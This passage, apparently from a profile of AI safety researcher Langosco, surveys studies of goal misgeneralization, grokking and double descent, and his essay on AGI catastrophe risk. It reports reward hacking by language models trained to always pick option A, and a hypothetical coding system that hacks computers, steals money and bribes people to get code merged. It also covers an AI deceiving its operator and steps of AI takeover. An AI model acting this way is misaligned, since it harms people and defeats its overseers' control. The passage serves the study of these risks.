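Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this for training regions of different sizes. The method improved performance on fully random mazes for seven sizes (2 to 7, and 9), with the largest gain at size 4. It didn't help at size 1, where the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable in training. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it could solve only 10% of mazes itself. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the paths in that test reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory take the result as a sign that a model can supervise tasks it can't do. That is promising, but their prompts told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese, whereas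 the original levels had left the goal ambiguous.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Krueger, changed the training objective. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return may therefore produce this agent if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

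Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best achievable return $V$ in a level $\theta$ and what the policy $\pi$ earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary selects the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however the available levels are distributed at deployment.

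They tested this in three small grid games, two with a mouse and cheese and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The most advanced one, which received the true best return for each level, succeeded in every game even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

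In practice, researchers usually don't know the best return and have to estimate it. In the keys-and-chests game, the same method with an estimated best return did worse than ordinary training, because high returns were so rare that the estimates were poor. The method also assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. When training started without distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

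*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof that goal misgeneralization is possible when no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the intended goal in training, because both goals have the same optimal policies there. A training method that may return any capable agent with optimal training behavior may therefore return this one, which then fails wherever the goals diverge. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is likely, since inductive bias could still favor the intended goal.

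Detection is another option. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies written as readable decision trees. In a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to find the goal in general. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. This is useful to know before deployment, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization.

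### Language models

An early measured case of goal misgeneralization involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question.

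Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment closer to CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the correct answer in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, compared with 82% without the biased training. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this bias, but size alone didn't predict which models would fail.

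A check of the numbers in the reasoning found that Qwen2.5-1.5B worked out the right number but still chose A in about 29% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-3B did so in about 19%. The preference for A also spread beyond math. On 50 questions from a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. On a single moral question, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models, but others kept choosing A, especially outside math.

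Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and the model's correct reasoning does show that it kept some capability. But "choose A" is barely a goal. Under the 2022 definition, the model would probably count as a device, because a fixed rule predicts its behavior well. The experiment is stronger evidence that a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule than that it can teach the model a wrong goal.

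In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced failures by teaching a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on the A questions selected Alice, along with her refusals. This raised accuracy on the A questions from 40% to 63% and cut it on the B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

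Their mathematical model of this process also suggests a reason agents learn proxy goals. In the model, when several policies earn the same top reward in training, the one that starts out most probable becomes even more probable relative to the others, so a small initial bias grows. Barzdukas and colleagues say that the failures they constructed may not resemble those that arise naturally.

Claims about goal misgeneralization in deployed systems are mostly conjecture. Shah and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained from human feedback, gave advice on shoplifting because it had learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But its trainers had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have favored such advice, and Shah and colleagues left the question open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that feedback may teach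 agents built on language models to look correct rather than be correct, and that small errors in the learned objective could affect many later actions, but it offers no measurements. Rewarding the appearance of correctness is also closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization.

### What people infer about advanced AI

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the keys-and-chests game to illustrate the difference between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. It also gives a concrete mechanism for Koch and colleagues' argument that skill makes a misdirected agent more dangerous. A system might plan by using one model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to score those outcomes. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions could make the results worse. The game can't confirm this mechanism,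 because nobody has shown that the 2022 agents plan this way. Ngo and colleagues treat how far such networks plan toward internal goals as an open question.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They use CoinRun to show that an AI can mislearn a perfectly specified goal. One example is enough to show this, but it doesn't establish how often advanced systems will mislearn goals or how bad the learned goals will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly uses the coin experiment to illustrate how misalignment can arise.

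*Institutional AI* (2026) describes these studies as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". That is too strong, because the 2022 researchers deliberately arranged for a proxy to match the reward and inferred the agents' goals from behavior.

Shah and colleagues offer the most detailed story of how the problem could become catastrophic. They imagine a coding system that learns to get people to click "merge" on its code, rather than to write good code. For a long time the best way to get those clicks is to write good code, but once the system is capable enough, it hacks other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. They call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

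## What has he argued about understanding neural networks and about AI risk?

Langosco's team expected inductive bias to decide which goal an agent learns when several fit its training, but they learned little from their games about how a network arrives at one solution. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) studied that question in a simpler setting, without agents or goals. Xander Davies, of Harvard, and Langosco contributed equally. The paper tries to explain two odd ways in which networks come to generalize, or correctly handle examples that were not in their training data.

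In grokking, a network soon gets nearly every training example right but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training with no apparent progress, it learns to get the new ones right too. In double descent, error on new examples falls, rises as the network overfits (fits its training data in ways that don't carry over), then falls again. This can happen as a single network trains or across finished networks of increasing size.

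Alethea Power and colleagues, who first described grokking in 2022, considered it distinct from double descent because the improvement comes so long after the network has fitted its training data. Davies and colleagues argue that the two are instances of the same thing. They make two claims:

- Both happen when a network learns some patterns quickly that generalize poorly, and others slowly that generalize well, and training ultimately favors the slow ones.
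- Patterns develop with model size in much the same way as they develop with training time. If so, grokking should also appear as networks get larger.

### A model of patterns

A "pattern" here is any mechanism that a network uses to classify some of its inputs, such as memorizing them or applying a rule of thumb. In the paper's mathematical model, pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly at time $t$ with probability

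$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve that rises around time $b_i$, at a speed set by $\alpha_i$, to a maximum of $\gamma_i$. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so training accuracy is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

For new examples, each pattern also has a generalization score $g_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $P_A$ be the probability that exactly the patterns in a set $A$ succeed on an example in training. Test accuracy is then

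$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}}=\sum_A P_A\,G(A),$$

where $G(A)$ is normally the average score of the patterns in $A$. Inductive bias enters through one exception. If a pattern is "preferred", its own score replaces the average in every set that includes it.

Suppose an overfitting pattern has reached a success rate of 0.9 and has a generalization score of 0.1. A slow, preferred pattern with a generalization score of 1 then develops, and its success rate rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The last column shows what would happen if the slow pattern were not preferred.

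| Success rate of slow pattern | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.595 |

Training accuracy barely changes while test accuracy goes from very poor to perfect, as in grokking. Without the preference, the network would still rely partly on the overfitting pattern, and test accuracy would stall at about 60%.

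Double descent requires a third pattern, a quick heuristic that generalizes well. If the heuristic succeeds half the time and has a score of 0.9, test accuracy starts at 0.45. When the overfitting pattern develops, it dilutes the heuristic and test accuracy falls to about 0.32. If the slow pattern then reaches a success rate of 0.6, test accuracy rises to about 0.73. Davies and colleagues found that they could turn double descent into grokking by changing only how successful the heuristic and the slow pattern eventually become.

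### The test on division

To test the second claim, Davies and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, $a/b$ is the whole number from 0 to 96 whose product with $b$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by 97. They trained networks of different widths for up to 400,000 steps.

Grokking appeared both over training time and as the networks got larger. Among networks trained for long enough, the test loss (a measure of error) first fell with size, then rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the whole training set, and then fell again. Davies and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of grokking with model size. The prediction succeeded, but only on one task and one type of network, and two curves can have the same shape for different reasons.

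They also identified one of the patterns. Early in training, the networks learn that zero divided by anything is zero, which is quick to learn and generalizes perfectly. This produces a small bump in test accuracy that Power and colleagues did not remark on, though it is visible in their original results. Accuracy on all other new problems then drops below chance, probably because each answer occurs only once for a given dividend, so a network that has memorized its training answers tends to repeat answers that can't be right for the remaining problems.

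### What the model leaves unexplained

The mathematical model describes these dynamics but does not derive them. Its users choose each pattern's speed, maximum success and generalization score, as well as which pattern is preferred. The equations don't explain why a network should prefer the slow pattern, and they don't include network size. The model also lets a network treat an example differently depending on whether it is in the training set. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this makes no literal sense, since a network's answer depends only on the input and the network, but they include it to represent overfitting.

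The model also does not explain goal misgeneralization. In the division task, the training and test problems come from the same table, so the pattern that generalizes well is the correct method. The CoinRun agent, however, faced a changed environment, where a pattern that inductive bias had favored was wrong.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, offer a reason for the preference. They build on earlier work by Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and others, which describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly but needs smaller weights to do the same job. As the training set grows, the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same, so beyond some critical amount of data the network eventually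 switches to generalizing.

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of different sizes on addition modulo 113. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new problems rose with size, fell to zero for mid-sized networks, and then rose again. With 3,000 examples accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or more there was no double descent. Grokking with model size also appeared only on the smaller training sets. This supports the finding by Davies and colleagues but shows that it depends on the amount of training data.

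Their explanation fits the second claim less well. The smallest networks generalize because they can't memorize all their training data, whereas larger ones can memorize it but switch to the more efficient solution. The weights grow in the smallest networks and shrink in the larger ones. So increasing the size of a network may not be much like training it for longer, even if the curves look alike. Huang and colleagues write that the proposed duality between size and time "remains to be empirically verified", which seems fair for the general claim, though both papers contain some evidence for it.

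Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, agree that speed matters but argue that the difference is between two parts of the network. The encoder turns inputs into an internal representation, and the readout, the last layer, turns that representation into an answer. In several grokking tasks, the readout quickly adapted to the training examples while the representation improved slowly. A substantial part of that improvement came before the sudden rise in test accuracy.

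Chou and colleagues' results are less favorable to a shared explanation of grokking and double descent. They studied a case of double descent in which they had deliberately mislabeled some training examples. Test accuracy fell as the representation deteriorated, and during the recovery the noisy labels dominated the updates to the readout. When they removed the wrong labels, the double descent disappeared. This doesn't look like the result of a slow, well-generalizing pattern taking over. But label noise can't be the only cause of double descent, because Davies and colleagues saw a small one in plain arithmetic.

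Chou and colleagues also re-examined a reported case of grokking on images of handwritten digits. The grokking depended on making the network's initial weights more than four times larger than usual and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, and it disappeared under standard training. The pattern model is probably a useful description of one way these curves can arise, but not of every case.

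### Does a science of deep learning help safety?

Davies and colleagues also discuss whether research like theirs is good for AI safety. They distinguish two kinds of research. One makes a system transparent, so that people can see what led to a particular output. The other, which they call the science of deep learning, seeks to understand more broadly why such systems work and how they change with size, data and training time.

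It could help by predicting when a network will acquire an ability or behavior. For example, developers might want a system that can do difficult engineering but can't model human beings. Or they might train a system to earn its operator's short-term approval, and want to know in advance whether it will start to deceive the operator once it is able to. Advance knowledge matters because developers may need to be confident that a model is safe before they scale it past the point where they could control it.

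The same knowledge could speed up dangerous capabilities, which Davies and colleagues call a major drawback. They tentatively argue that theory is somewhat more critical for safety than for capabilities. They think people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better than they do now, but building it safely is harder and will likely require a more robust theory. They say this argument is speculative and may be wrong.

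One weakness of the argument is that it compares how much AI developers and safety researchers need theory, not how much each would gain from it. Even if developers could reach human-level AI without a better theory, they might get there much sooner with one. The case for publishing would then depend on whether safety researchers could use the theory quickly enough.

### The 2024 survey

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of problems. It lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. Seven challenges concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern how developers build and deploy them, and five are sociotechnical, such as whose values to encode and how to govern the technology. Langosco is a co-author,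 but the author list doesn't mark him as one of the 14 major contributors or as an adviser, so the survey is weak evidence of his own views.

The survey's discussion of evaluation is close to the distinction at the center of his earlier work. When a language model fails a benchmark, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability, had the ability but failed to understand or adopt what people intended, or had the ability suppressed by safety training. Anwar and colleagues call for methods to tell these cases apart, and consider failures of intent the most important to avoid.

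They mention goal misgeneralization only briefly, citing the 2022 paper, as one way agents that keep learning after deployment could come to pursue misaligned goals. They write more about how finetuning (further training of an already trained model) generalizes. Safety finetuning is mostly in English but often carries over to other languages, though it can fail for languages with little training data or for text in an encoding such as base64. In one study they describe, of models that learn to score answers, adding a few training examples from the new setting did not reliably predict success there. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a great deal.

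Another problem is that users who instruct an agent in ordinary language rarely list everything it should leave alone, so the agent can complete the task and still do damage. Anwar and colleagues suggest adapting ideas from reinforcement learning, such as having the agent ask questions when it is unsure or act conservatively. This problem differs from goal misgeneralization because the stated goal is incomplete from the start.

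On mesa-optimization, they report that in controlled experiments transformers can run a learning algorithm internally, but that it is unclear whether models trained on ordinary language do.

The survey deliberately leaves out two subjects Langosco had written about. It describes the general understanding of deep learning as important but outside its scope, and it omits speculative risk to concentrate on problems that are imminent and relatively undisputed.

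### Uncertainty and catastrophe

The main source for his own views on catastrophe is an essay he posted in June 2023, *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023). He uses "P(doom)" for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes over, causes human extinction, or both. He disputes the argument that a high estimate must be overconfident because the future is hard to predict, but he does not argue for a particular value.

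Langosco distinguishes "default-success" situations from "default-failure" ones. Modern aviation is an example of the first, since accidents are rare and usually require several things to go wrong at once. A new computer program is default-failure because it usually crashes the first time it runs, and fixing one bug isn't enough when the next would crash it anyway. Langosco thinks default-failure is typical when people attempt something for the first time or face a competent adversary, and he notes that AGI involves both.

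In his imagined dispute, Alice gives a high P(doom) because nobody knows how to control an AGI or persuade people not to build one, and every plausible scenario she can think of ends badly. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her estimate should be much lower. Langosco had seen Bob's argument used against estimates of 10% as well as 90%. He thinks Alice and Bob disagree about whether AGI succeeds or fails by default, not about how uncertain the future is, and that if it fails by default, uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. For example, a security engineer who believes a system is insecure should not feel better when told she doesn't fully understand it.

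Bob should therefore offer concrete reasons for optimism, such as a plausible way to delay AGI for decades while researchers solve the technical problem. This seems like good advice about how to argue, and it also applies to Alice. She needs concrete reasons for thinking that failure is the default, which Langosco leaves to other writers.

Langosco also argues that a 90% estimate is not much harder to justify than a 10% one, given that the baseline risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero. He considers 0.1% a reasonable first reaction to the idea of AI catastrophe. Moving from there to 10% takes evidence that favors catastrophe by about 111 to 1, and moving from 10% to 90% takes a further 81 to 1, so the second step is nearly as demanding as the first. The second step is relatively small only if the starting point is far below 0.1%.

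Langosco accepts one version of Bob's argument. Someone who reasons their way to a probability of 99% should usually lower it to account for the chance that their reasoning is wrong. He sketches how a person might go from 99% to 90%. Most technical surprises would make things worse, because safety researchers who misjudge what the first AGI looks like will be badly prepared for it. But there could also be good surprises, such as stricter regulation, faster progress in interpretability or more concern among scientists. Each helpful combination is unlikely, but together they might add up to 10%. Langosco says these are not his numbers and his own estimate is not above 90%, but he reasons similarly and doesn't find the numbers crazy.

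The size of this adjustment depends on how likely catastrophe is if the reasoning is wrong. Call that probability $r$, and let $q$ be the chance that the reasoning is wrong. The overall estimate is

$$0.99(1-q)+rq.$$

If $q$ is one half, an overall estimate of 90% requires $r$ to be about 81%. Someone who puts $r$ at 20% should estimate about 60%. Both people are equally unsure of the reasoning, which supports Langosco's point that uncertainty alone doesn't settle the matter. But with this much doubt, an estimate of 90% requires catastrophe to be likely even if the argument for it fails.

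### Objections to the essay

Several readers objected to that requirement. On the EA Forum, a commenter called Sol3:2 pointed out that nearly all technologies made for economic benefit have turned out somewhere between tolerable and very good, and that companies have a strong incentive to make AI useful, which would make success the natural starting assumption. Under the Alignment Forum version of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, one commenter compared AGI to a bomb made from a hypothetical chemical, and argued that the uncertainty is about whether anyone can make the chemical or whether it would react at all, not about whether the bomb would be easy to defuse. Surprises of that kind would lower the risk. Langosco's claim that most surprises are bad is more convincing to someone who already accepts that a powerful, goal-directed AGI is coming.

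The most detailed exchange was with the commenter titotal, who described himself as a "default-success guy". He divided catastrophe into four steps: people develop highly intelligent AI, it rebels, it defeats humanity, and it then kills or enslaves everyone. Being about 90% confident in catastrophe requires roughly 97% confidence in each step, since $0.97^4\approx0.89$. He did not think pessimists had nearly enough evidence for that.

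Langosco first replied that this holds only if the steps are independent, which they aren't. titotal explained that he meant the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, and that multiplying such probabilities is valid even when the steps are related. Langosco conceded the point. He then argued that some steps are easy to be confident about. If people build something far more capable than humanity and it rebels, humanity will almost certainly lose. Whether it rebels is the familiar question of how hard alignment is. He was least sure whether anyone would build far-superhuman AGI in the next 30 years or so.

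That last doubt affects the overall risk. If the chance of building such a system in that period were 90%, the overall risk could reach 90% only if the other three steps were certain. titotal thought the first step was the most likely of the four and the third extremely unlikely, because he found none of the proposed takeover scenarios plausible. By then they were arguing about particular steps rather than uncertainty in general, which is the kind of discussion the essay had called for.

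In other brief forum comments, Langosco wrote that he considered existential risk from AI more probable than other existential risks. He did not expect AI systems to pursue goals with perfect coherence, but thought it sensible to treat them as coherent enough that people couldn't rely on their confusion to shut them down. He also doubted that anyone would build a fully aligned "sovereign" AGI, one that acts on its own authority, even after solving alignment. It seemed easier to him to build a system that accepts correction or has limited abilities by design. Such a system would be less powerful than one built purely for capability, so he was skeptical that aligned AIs could simply match whatever unaligned ones do. The person he was answering replied that an AI can accept correction without being limited, and might therefore still compete.
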